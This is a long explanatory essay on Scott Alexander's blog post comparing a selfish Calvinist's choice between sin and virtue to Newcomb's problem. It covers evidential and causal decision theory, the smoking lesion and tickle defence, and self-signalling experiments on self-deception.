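# "You May Already Be A Sinner": Scott Alexander on predestination, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

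## The post and the puzzle of predestination

"You May Already Be A Sinner" is a short blog post by the American psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander. He published it under the name Yvain on 9 March 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and its failures. Alexander asks how a selfish Calvinist ought to live if God decided long ago whether he will go to Heaven or Hell. He might as well enjoy himself, since nothing he does can change God's decision. But the people bound for Heaven are those who live virtuously, and he would like to be one of them. Alexander answers in his last line that he would choose sin if and only if he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction that philosophers have disagreed about since 1969. In both puzzles, a person must decide whether to do something because it is a sign of a good outcome, even though doing it does not help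 cause that outcome.

### Election and its signs

Calvinism is the branch of Protestantism that descends from the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin. In a passage of the *Institutes* quoted at the head of *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin* (Howell 2009), Calvin defines predestination as the eternal decree by which God "determined within himself what he willed to become of each man". Those whom God chose for Heaven are the elect, and the rest are the reprobate. Calvinists hold that nobody deserves election. They call it unconditional because God's choice does not depend on anything the elect do or anything he foresees them doing. Several of Alexander's readers later based an objection on this.

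A virtuous life therefore does not earn salvation, but Calvinists still expected the elect to live differently from the reprobate. In Alexander's account, the reprobate sin because God has damned them, rather than being damned for their sins, since a soul with no connection to God drifts toward sin. Conduct is thus a symptom of being saved or damned, though accounts differ on how reliable it is. Alexander supposes that the elect always live piously and the reprobate always sin, while Howell says only that a Christian life gives a hint.

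Believers also looked for signs of election that had little to do with outward behaviour. *The Puritans would one-box*, a blog post that makes much the same comparison as Alexander, quotes a long passage by Stearns and Brawner on how the Puritans searched their own religious experience for such signs. In 1592 William Perkins published a work on how a man may know whether he is a child of God, and many sermons and treatises on the question followed. In the Massachusetts Bay Colony, church elders judged candidates for membership by listening to their spiritual histories and questioning them. Elders and treatise-writers both found it difficult to tell true faith and repentance from the imitations that hope and fear can produce, and the same difficulty faces anyone who behaves well to reassure himself.

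The most famous account of how the doctrine affected people is Max Weber's, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Weber thought that concern for the afterlife dominated the most religious minds of the period. According to *The Assurance Debate in Max Weber* (Palombaro, 2017), he held that belief in predestination made Calvinists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries anxious about their salvation, and that they found some assurance in economic success, which they took for a sign of God's blessing. Palombaro himself maintains that no form of Calvinism ever expressed such anxiety. Zafirovski (2018), in *Calvinist predestination and the spirit of capitalism*, argues that Weber's thesis depends on the doctrine of predestination, and so on whether that doctrine was really unique in its theology and social consequences.

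The Puritan treatises give Weber partial support. Plenty of believers evidently wanted to know whether they were elect, but wanting to know is weaker than dread, and the readers whom Stearns and Brawner describe examined their experience of conversion more than their finances. Weber's anxious Calvinist is probably safest treated as a type. The puzzle doesn't depend on the history. It requires only a believer who prefers Heaven to Hell and thinks that how he lives is evidence of where he is going.

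### Aaron, Zachary and Tversky

Alexander opens with Calvin's warning that anyone who pries into predestination "will enter a labyrinth from which he can find no exit". He then imagines two Calvinists, Aaron and Zachary, who care only about their own happiness, so love of God plays no part in their decisions. Aaron reasons that God has already settled his fate, whatever he does on Earth, and that he may as well have fun. He spends his days on sex, debauchery and comments on anti-theist blogs. Zachary concludes that Aaron must be one of the reprobate and resolves to avoid the same fate by living piously. He becomes a great minister, and when he dies his whole congregation decides that he must have been one of the elect, though Alexander leaves open whether they are right.

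Zachary's resolution is ambiguous. If he thinks piety will move him from the damned to the saved, he has misunderstood his own religion. The reading worth arguing about is that he knows God chose the saved long ago, and wants to live as they do so that he will have every reason to expect Heaven.

Alexander asks his readers which path they would take, then brings in Amos Tversky, the Stanford psychologist famous for his work on biases in judgement, who on Alexander's telling recommends a life of sin because correlation is not causation. Virtue and Heaven go together only because election causes both, so becoming more virtuous does nothing to change whether someone is elect. Alexander compares this to the fact that people who own more cars live longer. The rich buy more cars and also live longer, but buying a second car wouldn't help anyone live longer.

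The analogy gets the direction of causation right, but, as a commenter noted, the link between cars and long life is loose. Plenty of people with three cars die young. Alexander's Calvinism, by contrast, has no exceptions, and he relied on this when he defended the virtuous life.

Much of the rest of the post is about an experiment by Tversky and George Quattrone, in which people changed how long they held a hand in freezing water depending on what they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart. Alexander is mainly interested in what the experiment shows about self-deception, and he returns to the Calvinists only at the end. There he respectfully suggests that Tversky might be wrong about predestination. He says that if he were a Calvinist, he would choose sin if and only if he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he does not explain.

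### Newcomb's problem and the closing sentence

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would two-box. Because it has already done this, your choice can't change the contents.

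The case for taking both boxes is that the million is either in the closed box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. Howell imagines a friend who wants you to be rich and has learned from the truthful predictor whether the million is there. Whatever the friend learned, he would tell you to take both. The case for taking only the closed box is that people who did so went home with a million, while people who took both went home with $1,000, and you have no particular reason to think yourself an exception. Howell's impression is that most people new to the problem would take one box.

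Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, mapped the Calvinist's choice onto Newcomb's problem. God is the predictor, Heaven is the $1 million, and the pleasure of a dissolute life is the guaranteed $1,000.

| | Closed box full / one of the elect | Closed box empty / one of the reprobate |
|---|---|---|
| **One box / virtue** | $1,000,000 / hard work, then Heaven | $0 / hard work, then Hell |
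| **Both boxes / sin** | $1,001,000 / partying, then Heaven | $1,000 / partying, then Hell |

In each column the lower entry is better than the upper one, so the Calvinist does better by sinning whichever group he is in. But if the sign is reliable, almost everyone ends up in the top left or the bottom right, and the top left is far better. In Howell's version, Satan takes the friend's role. He knows whether a pious man named Jacob is among the elect, and would urge him to sin either way. The Calvinist can reply that everyone he has noticed acting on that argument ended up in Hell.

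The payoffs assume that sin is more fun than virtue, which Alexander establishes through Aaron's debauchery. *The Puritans would one-box* questions whether laziness would have made a Puritan happier, and if it would not, the Puritan isn't tempted to be lazy and the puzzle doesn't arise.

Alexander's closing sentence links the two choices but doesn't commit him to either. A statement of the form "A if and only if B" is true when A and B are both true or both false, so it holds for someone who would take both boxes and live like Aaron, and also for someone who would take one box and live like Zachary. It excludes only the mixtures. A commenter called Nebu promptly admitted to one of these, saying that Nebu would sin but take one box, and had trouble explaining why. Alexander's remark that Tversky might be wrong suggests he was leaning toward one-boxing, but a convinced two-boxer could accept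 the closing sentence as written and still agree with Tversky.

In this sentence, Alexander is also predicting what he himself would do. Others have since turned it into a rule. On LessWrong, kallisti summarizes the argument as the claim that sin is the right choice for a Calvinist exactly when taking both boxes is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. This is a stronger claim because it requires the two problems to be alike in everything that bears on a rational choice, whereas a person may simply happen to answer both the same way.

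### What Alexander added in the comments

He picked a side only after publishing, when a reader pointed him to evidential decision theory (EDT) as the wrong reason for taking one box. Under EDT, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects and gives no weight to what the act merely indicates. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, calls the first kind of act auspicious and the second efficacious. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, contrasts good news with good effects. The two usually coincide, because most acts that indicate a good result do so by causing it. On the standard reading they differ in Newcomb's problem, where EDT favours taking one box and CDT favours taking both.

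Alexander thanked the reader for the term and wrote that he had just Googled it and looked very briefly at the two theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). He accepted that EDT was flawed, that CDT was better, and that EDT gave the wrong answer in the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. He wrote that he would still be a virtuous Calvinist, because every virtuous Calvinist in history had gone to Heaven and every sinful one to Hell, and "if the decision theorists don't like that, they can go to hell."

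The post doesn't mention the smoking lesion or either of the two theories. It is a mistake to read it as a defence of EDT, because Alexander had barely heard of EDT when he wrote it, and he conceded the general case against the theory in the same comment where he chose the act EDT recommends.

### Earlier and later versions

Philosophers had compared Newcomb's predictor to God well before 2009. William Lane Craig, in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), considered the paradox the most provocative illustration of theological fatalism, the worry that God's knowledge of what you will do leaves you unable to do anything else. Craig wrote about foreknowledge, but the Calvinist puzzle also requires a verdict on a person's soul that correlates with his conduct.

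Sources for that version appear in the comments under Bertram's post. Christopher Stephens wrote that the Calvinist is a standard example in decision theory textbooks, citing page 111 of Michael Resnik's *Choices* (1987), and added that Resnik does not connect it with Weber. Stephens then checked Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* and reported that Jeffrey mentions the American theologian Jonathan Edwards's struggle with predestination as a theological version of the same paradox. This account of both books relies solely on Stephens's comments, and he gave no page number for Jeffrey.

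The link with Weber came later, in an article on the Weber thesis and Newcomb's problem that the Lithuanian scholar Zenonas Norkus published in Max Weber Studies in 2005. In the title, Norkus asks whether Western capitalism came from an error in reasoning. That is a fair question for two-boxers, who ought to think that Weber's thrifty Calvinists denied themselves for nothing. Bertram noticed the parallel independently while reading a postgraduate dissertation, and credited Norkus with noticing it first.

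Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length argument for EDT, has a section called "Predestination" in its introduction (section 0.6). It comes right after the section that presents the two theories and about forty pages before the one on Newcomb's problem. According to a comment on *The Puritans would one-box*, Ahmed uses the Calvinist to lead readers into that problem.

In a review of *Newcomb’s Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow applies the problem to single choices rather than a whole life. He writes that Calvinists face a kind of Newcomb problem with each new temptation. Their theology may be false, but they face the decision because they believe it. The example is useful because, unlike cases with boxes and superhuman predictors, it describes a situation that actual people may have been in.

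Whether the Calvinist's choice is a Newcomb problem depends on the definition. Joyce includes any choice in which one option reliably indicates a good state of affairs without causing it, while the other indicates a bad state but has some benefit of its own. His opening example involves an imaginary gene and no predictor, and Alexander's Calvinist meets his definition without further argument. José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the volume that Gallow reviews, reserves the term for cases in which EDT and CDT lead to different choices. He accepts that people face choices like the Calvinist's but denies that these are Newcomb problems, because he thinks that in realistic cases both theories would lead a well-informed agent to the same choice.

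## The cold-water experiment and what it shows about Calvinists

The experiment in Alexander's post comes from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). They wanted to know whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome even when the acts don't cause it. They called such acts diagnostic. In Alexander's version of Calvinism, Zachary's piety is a diagnostic act.

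### What happened in the water

Thirty-eight undergraduates first held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it. The experimenters then told them that people have one of two types of heart. A Type I heart works poorly and tends to cause early death, while a Type II heart goes with a long and healthy life. The medical facility where the experiment took place and the charts students saw of life expectancy for each type helped make this invented story believable (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, *Self-deception as self-signalling*, 2010). The experimenters told some students that people with good hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the rest that they tolerate it worse. Everyone then spent a minute on an exercise bike and put an arm back in the water.

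On the second immersion, the students' tolerance changed in whichever direction they had heard was healthy. According to a commenter who looked up the article, students who thought endurance was a good sign lasted an average of 11.84 seconds longer than before, and students who thought it was a bad sign lasted an average of 7.63 seconds less. The result is convincing because exercise or practice might change how long anyone can bear cold water, but neither would move the two groups in opposite directions. Another commenter suggested that the story had only given the students a reason to find out their true limits, but that doesn't explain why one group pulled out sooner than before.

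*Real self-deception* (Mele 1997) reports that most of the students denied having tried to change their result. A significant minority admitted it, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. That seems sensible, since someone who knows she held on for the sake of the result has little reason to trust it.

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about who decides elections. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of unsigned student notes, independents decide under one theory, and under the other the party that gets more of its own supporters to the polls wins. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote, because their own vote would then be a sign that like-minded people were voting too, although it had the same causal effect under both theories. This is weaker evidence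 than the cold-water experiment because the students were only answering a questionnaire about an imaginary election.

### Alexander's retelling

Alexander describes the design of the cold-water experiment accurately, but he says the students concluded that they must have good hearts, which leaves out the pessimistic minority. He also attributes two views to Tversky: that Calvinists ought to sin, and that a blind spot about hidden causes explains why so many of them lived virtuously. The experiment supports only the second view. In their own summary, Quattrone and Tversky make a claim about which acts people select and give no advice, though the phrase "the voter's illusion" in their subtitle suggests they thought the voters were making a mistake. The recommendation to sin is probably Alexander's extrapolation, in keeping with his joke that Tversky was a "bias-fighting superhero".

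Alexander thought the experiment was also a case of self-deception. On his reading, one level of a student's mind irrationally chooses to leave the hand in the water, and another level, unaware of that choice, takes the result as evidence of a healthy heart. A commenter asked why any part of the mind had to be unaware, since a student might consciously decide to try extra hard because a good result would be good evidence. The students who admitted trying may have reasoned this way, but it didn't reassure them.

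Alexander compares the students' behaviour with self-handicapping, in which people create an obstacle for themselves so they can blame it if they fail. Someone who goes out drinking the night before an exam needn't conclude from a bad mark that he is stupid. Alexander argues that both tricks protect a person's self-image only if he doesn't realize he is using them. The students who admitted trying were pessimistic, which fits this well. But the drinker makes a bad result less informative, whereas the student in the water produces a good result and then treats it as stronger evidence than it is.

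### Acting for the sake of good news

Alexander inferred that the students believed, on some level, that a longer immersion could give them a different heart. They needn't have believed anything so strange if good news was worth something to them in itself. Bodner and Prelec had made this idea into a model of choice, which they called self-signalling. An agent is uncertain about some important fact about herself that she can't discover by introspection, and she learns about it from what she does. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec write her total utility as

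V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

In this formula, x is the act, θ is the hidden characteristic, θ° is its actual value, and u is the ordinary utility of the outcome. For each possible value of θ, v(θ) is how pleasant or unpleasant it would be to discover that value, and p(θ | x) is the probability she gives it after seeing herself do x. The sum is the diagnostic utility of the act, and λ is the weight she gives it. In the experiment, x is the number of seconds in the water, u is the discomfort, θ is her sensitivity to cold, and v is the relief or anxiety of learning what that sensitivity implies about her heart.

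Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student has heard that endurance is a good sign and thinks she has a 50% chance of a good heart. Knowing her heart was good would be worth 10 units to her, and knowing it was bad would be worth nothing. Holding on for another twelve seconds causes her 3 units of discomfort, and λ is 1. If she takes her own behaviour at face value, holding on might raise her estimate to 80% and pulling out might lower it to 20%. Holding on is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 units and pulling out is worth 2, so she holds on and feels better about her heart.

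Suppose she realizes why she is holding on, and thinks she would do the same with either kind of heart. She then learns nothing from holding on, so her estimate stays at 50% and holding on is worth 5 − 3 = 2. Pulling out would still be bad news. If it lowered her estimate to 10%, it would be worth only 1, so she holds on but isn't reassured. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a doctoral student who keeps saying she will finish her dissertation on time. Nobody, including her, learns much from this, but everyone would believe her if she said she wouldn't finish.

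This may describe some Calvinists better than Alexander's picture of a divided mind. Prelec (2011) uses the model in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* to explain why a doctrine that seems to give people reason to relax went with such strict discipline. He quotes Weber's remark that good works were the means "not of purchasing salvation, but of getting rid of the fear of damnation". A Calvinist couldn't make up for an hour of weakness with extra virtue later, because he was looking for signs of whether he was already one of the elect. The more regular his life became, the more a single lapse stood out, which gave him a reason to live even more regularly. Such a believer might behave well for decades without feeling sure of Heaven, because he dreaded what he would learn from a lapse.

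### Whether the students deceived themselves

The students may have been trying to impress the experimenters. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that a long immersion let a student show off toughness and a healthy heart, and that a Calvinist's good conduct likewise impresses his neighbours. A wish to look tough can't explain why some students pulled out early, but a wish to look healthy can. A student performing for the experimenters would also have had a motive to deny it afterwards, so the denials don't rule this explanation out. Another commenter proposed a test in which students would hear about the heart types as gossip from a fellow subject, so they wouldn't expect the experimenters to know they had heard.

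A different experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec weakens this explanation. They asked 85 Princeton students to sort 100 Korean characters into male-looking and female-looking. The students then saw the characters again in a new order, and before each one they guessed which kind was coming. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, with the majority opinion of an earlier group as the answer key. A student who guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could classify it as male, but this would not make the guess correct and would probably lose him two cents.

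When the three best guessers stood to win $40, the students reversed their original classification to match their guess in 23.4% of trials, and reversed it against their guess in 8.6%. When the $40 went to the three best classifiers, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%. If the students had only been careless, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common. They seem to have biased their judgement toward the good news that they had guessed right, and to have done so more when that news mattered more to them. It is hard to see whom they would have impressed by calling a character male, although deceiving themselves cost them only two cents each time.

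The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that many students in the cold-water experiment tried to shift their tolerance and that most of those who denied it were sincere. He objects to Quattrone and Tversky's further claim that these students unconsciously believed they had tried. He argues that wanting a healthy heart, and believing that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one, is enough to explain their behaviour. Mele imagines a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but who believes, even unconsciously, that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. People can be wrong about their motives without secretly knowing the truth. This mistake was especially easy for the students to make, because most people think they can't control their pain threshold.

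Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this expects motivation to explain too much. A desire might bias how someone interprets evidence, but the students manufactured the evidence. Whatever made them hold on longer must have registered the difference between their natural limit and the one they showed. This is a good argument against treating the students as merely biased, but it doesn't show that they had a hidden belief. In discussing an experiment in which people failed to recognize recordings of their own voices, Mele had already argued that a bodily reaction to something need not amount to a belief about it. Philosophers still disagree about whether self-deception is intentional (*Self-Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006, revised 2023).

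Self-deception also seems to require some doubt about what one has done. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told people that speed at tracking dots on a screen was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. In four experiments, people deceived themselves only when their feedback was vague instead of exact. Sloman and colleagues think that people intervene to change a result and then treat it as something they have merely observed, which is difficult with a precise number in front of them. "As long as I could bear it" is vague enough to allow this, and church elders found that many of the signs Puritans looked for were vague too. Alexander's Calvinism has no exceptions, so it leaves less room for self-deception.

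The original experiment had only 38 students, so it needed repeating. The same three researchers nearly repeated it in *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), where women changed how long they tolerated pain when they thought it was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. Their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that such people hold two explanations of their behaviour, that they chose it and that it was outside their control, and favour whichever is more flattering. This would let someone deny trying without being wholly sincere or wholly dishonest, and it is probably the most believable account of the students who denied it.

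### Whether the choice could be rational

None of this shows that acting for good news is irrational, and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks it can be rational. In *Not to Know What One Knows*, he defends Weber's Calvinists against the charge of self-deception. On the usual view, a Calvinist who works hard to acquire the signs of grace must believe he is putting himself among the elect, and must hide that belief from himself to believe that God put him there. Lutherans similarly accused Calvinists of believing in salvation by works. Dupuy replies that the Calvinist need only believe that God chose him and that he was still free to live differently. If he had lived differently, he would have been one of the damned. Dupuy follows the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in calling this a counterfactual power over the past. The Calvinist doesn't cause God's decree, but the decree would have been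 different if he had chosen differently.

In *Temps et rationalité* (1994), Dupuy extends this defence to other choices in which a common factor causes both the act and the outcome. It works badly for the students in the water. A student who held on for an extra twelve seconds would have had the same heart if she had pulled out, and only her evidence would have been different. Dupuy's Calvinist avoids this problem only if God's decree really does vary with how he chooses to live. The experiment can't show whether it does, or which choice is rational. Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can say that the students made a common mistake, while someone who would take one box can say that they were right to want good news but wrong about how to get it.

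They were wrong because a sign loses much of its value when people can produce it at will. The students could evidently move their results by several seconds in either direction, so a student who knew she had done this would learn little about her heart. The tickle defence of evidential decision theory makes a similar point about agents who know their own inclinations. But acting for the sake of a sign doesn't always ruin it. Prelec imagines a smoker who craves one cigarette and believes deep down either that he will never smoke again or that he will smoke forever, but can't tell by introspection which he believes. Finding out that he will never smoke again would be worth 2 units to him. The cigarette is worth 1 unit if he is going to quit and 3 if he isn't, so he abstains in the first case and smokes in the second. His choice tells him which case he is in, even though he abstains partly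 for the good news, because the hidden condition affects how strongly he is tempted. Similarly, Zachary's piety should reassure him if the reprobate, reasoning just as he does, would still find sin too tempting to give up, but not if they could keep up a pious life as well as he can.

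## Why the two decision theories disagree about virtue

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common form that makes the difference easy to see. When the act and the hidden state of affairs together settle the outcome, as they do for the Calvinist, their formulas reduce to

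EDT: U(A) = Σ P(K | A) V(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A, K)

Here A is an act, K is a possible state of the things the act can't influence, and V(A, K) is the value of doing A in that state. The Calvinist's sum covers two states, being elect and being reprobate. EDT weights each state by its probability given that he does the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability, since nothing he does will change which state he is in.

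### Scoring virtue and sin

Suppose Heaven is worth 1,000 and Hell is worth 0, and the pleasures of sin add 10 wherever the sinner ends up. Someone who lives virtuously is 99% likely to be elect, and someone who sins is 1% likely. EDT gives these scores:

Virtue: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990

Sin: 0.01 × 1,010 + 0.99 × 10 = 20

CDT uses the same probability of election, p, for both acts:

Virtue: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000p

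Sin: p × 1,010 + (1 − p) × 10 = 1,000p + 10

Sin scores 10 more than virtue whatever p is. The value of p depends on what the man expects to do. If he thinks he is equally likely to live either way, p is 50% and the scores are 500 for virtue and 510 for sin. As he realizes that he is going to follow CDT and sin, p falls toward 1% and the scores fall toward 10 and 20. He ends up expecting only about 20 as a sinner, the same as under EDT, but he thinks that virtue would have left him with 10 less.

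EDT can favour virtue even when conduct is a poor sign of election. If the probability of election is q given virtue and 1 − q given sin, virtue scores 1,000q and sin scores 1,000(1 − q) + 10, so EDT favours virtue whenever q is above 0.505. More generally, election has to be more than one percentage point more likely given virtue than given sin. Even the hint of election that Howell thinks a Christian life provides could be enough.

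These calculations fail if Heaven is infinitely good. Any chance of Heaven above zero is then worth an infinite amount, so a 99% chance is no better than a 1% chance, and virtue and sin tie under both theories. EDT can still separate them if the sign has no exceptions, because a sinner then has no chance of Heaven and sin scores only 10. Adding an infinitely bad Hell makes the problem worse, because both theories must then subtract infinity from infinity. The simplest fix is to give Heaven a very large finite value, which makes EDT favour virtue on even weaker evidence. If Heaven is worth a million, a gap of just over a thousandth of a percentage point in the chance of Heaven is enough.

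### The elect sinner

CDT recommends sinning, as does the dominance argument that sinning is better for both the elect and the reprobate. Arguments of this form can go wrong. A sick man might reason that he will either recover or die, and that in either case he saves money by not calling a doctor. Both theories reject this reasoning, CDT because a doctor might cure him and EDT because people who call doctors are more likely to recover. Ahmed accepts a dominance argument only when the acts are no evidence about which state obtains, while defenders of CDT accept one whenever the acts don't influence the state. The Calvinist's choice is evidence about whether he is elect but doesn't influence it, so the dominance argument can't settle the dispute without assuming that one side is right.

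Alexander's premise that the elect always live piously makes the argument for sinning look worse. By that argument, an elect man could have 1,010 by sinning instead of 1,000. But no elect man has ever sinned, and no one who lived piously has gone to Hell, so everyone scores either 1,000 for virtue or 10 for sin.

Ahmed's case Betting on the Past has the same structure. Alice believes that the past determines what she does, and she has to take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends the first bet because it is $9 better either way. But if she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Nobody in her position wins the $10, just as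 no sinner in Alexander's story reaches Heaven.

Defenders of CDT reply that when Alice takes the first bet and loses $1, she would have lost $10 on the second. Likewise, a pious man in Heaven would have had more fun if he had sinned. This assumes he would still have been elect, which would break a rule that has no exceptions. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if anyone in a deterministic world had chosen differently, either the laws of nature would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Defenders of CDT can treat the elect sinner as one more harmless violation, but it's odd to decide how to live based on an outcome you are certain won't happen.

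Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees that Alice should take the second bet, and proposes a mixture of the two theories. An agent should use EDT if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine what she will do, CDT if she is certain that they don't, and a combination of the two if she is unsure. The idea is that she should assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts she can't influence. Since a pious life is compatible only with being elect, Alexander's Calvinist should live piously.

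Awkwardly, the advice of Kment's theory can change suddenly. Imagine a Calvinist who gives himself a 50% chance of election and thinks that God's decree makes his conduct 99.99% certain. Virtue scores 500 and sin scores 510. If he becomes convinced that the decree makes his conduct completely certain, the scores jump to 1,000 and 10. Kment replies that we should expect the jump, because the man now learns something about his election from the mere fact that an act is open to him. This explains the jump, but it is still hard to believe that a difference of a hundredth of a percent should decide how someone spends his life.

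### Choosing what God has already settled

When a reader objected to Alexander's saying that he would "choose" to be a virtuous Calvinist, he replied that ordinary physics raises the same problem, as a commenter called Cleonid had suggested. The positions of particles in the early universe determined whether he will get out of bed tomorrow, so he is either one of the elect, whose genes and environment make them get up, or one of the reprobate, who will lie in bed all day. He will still wake up and face what seems like a choice, and he is happy to call it one. He assumes that God's decree affects conduct through the soul, much as physical causes affect it through the brain.

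Alexander's reply works well against anyone who thinks predestination makes deliberation pointless. Nebu, the commenter who would sin but take one box, argued that in a predestined world you might as well take the path of least resistance. But God would have settled that too, and someone who gives up trying because of this argument has still decided for a reason. The reply leaves open which life to choose, since Aaron could defend his own use of the word in the same way.

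Determinism also causes trouble for CDT. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a broad family, including the standard versions of CDT, can recommend both betting on deterministic laws that people have good reason to believe and taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the proof assumes the agent assigns the same probabilities in both problems, but that learning what the prizes are may reasonably change what the agent expects to do, and so her other beliefs.

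### The smoking lesion

The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, as CDT recommends. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

A commenter told Alexander that his Calvinist was in the same position as Susan, with reprobation as the lesion, sin as smoking, and Hell as cancer. The commenter accepted that virtue would make sense if God predicted how people would act and then saved or damned them accordingly. But Alexander had said that election causes conduct, which would make virtue as pointless as Susan giving up cigarettes.

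Alexander replied that the lesion affects only the craving to smoke. Once a smoker has noticed whether she has a strong craving, her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. He understood election, however, to cause the whole decision. If he reasons about decision theory and concludes that he should be virtuous, God's decree caused that conclusion too, so it is evidence that he is elect. Alexander added that he would live a life of sin if God rejected anyone whose virtue came from something other than a natural disposition, because virtue adopted because of an argument would then not help him.

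Alexander imagined a trillion earlier Calvinists, all rationalists who had been through this same argument. Some favoured sin and some favoured virtue, and a few on each side changed their minds. Everyone who finally chose virtue went to Heaven, and everyone who finally chose sin went to Hell. He asked why anyone in their position should expect to be the first exception.

Alexander's example of a trillion Calvinists addresses a common complaint about EDT, that it treats the person deciding as a random member of a crowd. Statistics about smokers in general may not apply well to a smoker who has thought carefully about lesions. But all of Alexander's Calvinists have thought carefully, and their decisions still perfectly predict whether they are saved. This can happen only if election influences which arguments people find convincing. If the argument for virtue persuaded everyone, there would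 be no sinners, and a virtuous life would not distinguish the elect from the reprobate.

A defender of CDT can agree that he will go to Hell if he sins, but say that he was going there anyway. Isaacs and Levinstein note that when one-boxers point out that they are richer, he can also reply that they are comparing the wrong people. Among those who find the closed box full, two-boxers leave with more. This reply doesn't work against the trillion Calvinists, because there are no elect sinners among them to compare with the virtuous. He has to rely entirely on what would have happened if one of the elect had sinned.

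### The tickle defence

Philosophers call Alexander's point about cravings the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells published in the early 1980s. Eells argued that a person's act is linked to the hidden fact through her beliefs and desires, and that she can feel their pull, the "tickle", before she acts. Once she has taken this feeling into account, the act gives her no further evidence of that fact. Susan's craving may be a sign that she has the lesion, but smoking is no further sign of it, so under EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it.

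Alexander didn't notice that this helps EDT. He called the smoking lesion a self-evident counterexample, but in the same comment he explained why smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. If his explanation is right, EDT gives the right answer and he conceded too much.

Ahmed's version of the defence assumes that the lesion causes smoking only through the smoker's present desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough that she would learn nothing new about them from smoking, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's chapter, observes that a gene would most plausibly make people smoke by giving them a strong urge, and that people can usually tell whether they have one. Eells thought the defence also led EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed uses it for realistic medical cases but still favours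 taking one box.

The defence can also reverse EDT's verdict on the Calvinist. Suppose he feels drawn to piety and, given this feeling, is 70% likely to be elect however he lives. EDT then scores virtue at 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 and sin at 0.7 × 1,010 + 0.3 × 10 = 710. CDT gives the same scores when p is 70%, so both theories recommend sin.

For this to work, the feeling has to account for almost all of the evidence his conduct would provide. If election were still 71% likely given virtue and 69% likely given sin, EDT would score virtue at 710 and sin at 700, and would favour virtue again. Susan can probably ignore a small leftover correlation, because she might enjoy smoking enough to accept a slightly higher probability of cancer. Even a tiny correlation matters to a Calvinist, because he is comparing a few decades of fun with Heaven.

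The defence fails completely in Alexander's version of Calvinism. If no sinner is ever elect, a man who feels drawn to piety but sins anyway is certainly damned. Under EDT, virtue is worth 1,000 and sin 10, whatever he feels. The 70% example makes sense only if some of the reprobate are pious and some of the elect sin.

The defence also fails for people who, like Prelec's smoker, can't tell what they are inclined to do. They can still learn something from their own conduct, so EDT still gives them a reason to be virtuous.

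It also fails if the hidden cause affects reasoning as well as desire. If a lesion made people find arguments for smoking unusually convincing, a smoker who noticed only her cravings would miss part of the evidence, because being convinced would also be a sign of the lesion. Alexander thinks election works this way. Advice can still be useful even if the elect will accept it anyway and the reprobate can't, because a Calvinist doesn't know which he is until he has finished thinking. If the argument for virtue persuades him and he acts on it, he gains evidence that he is elect.

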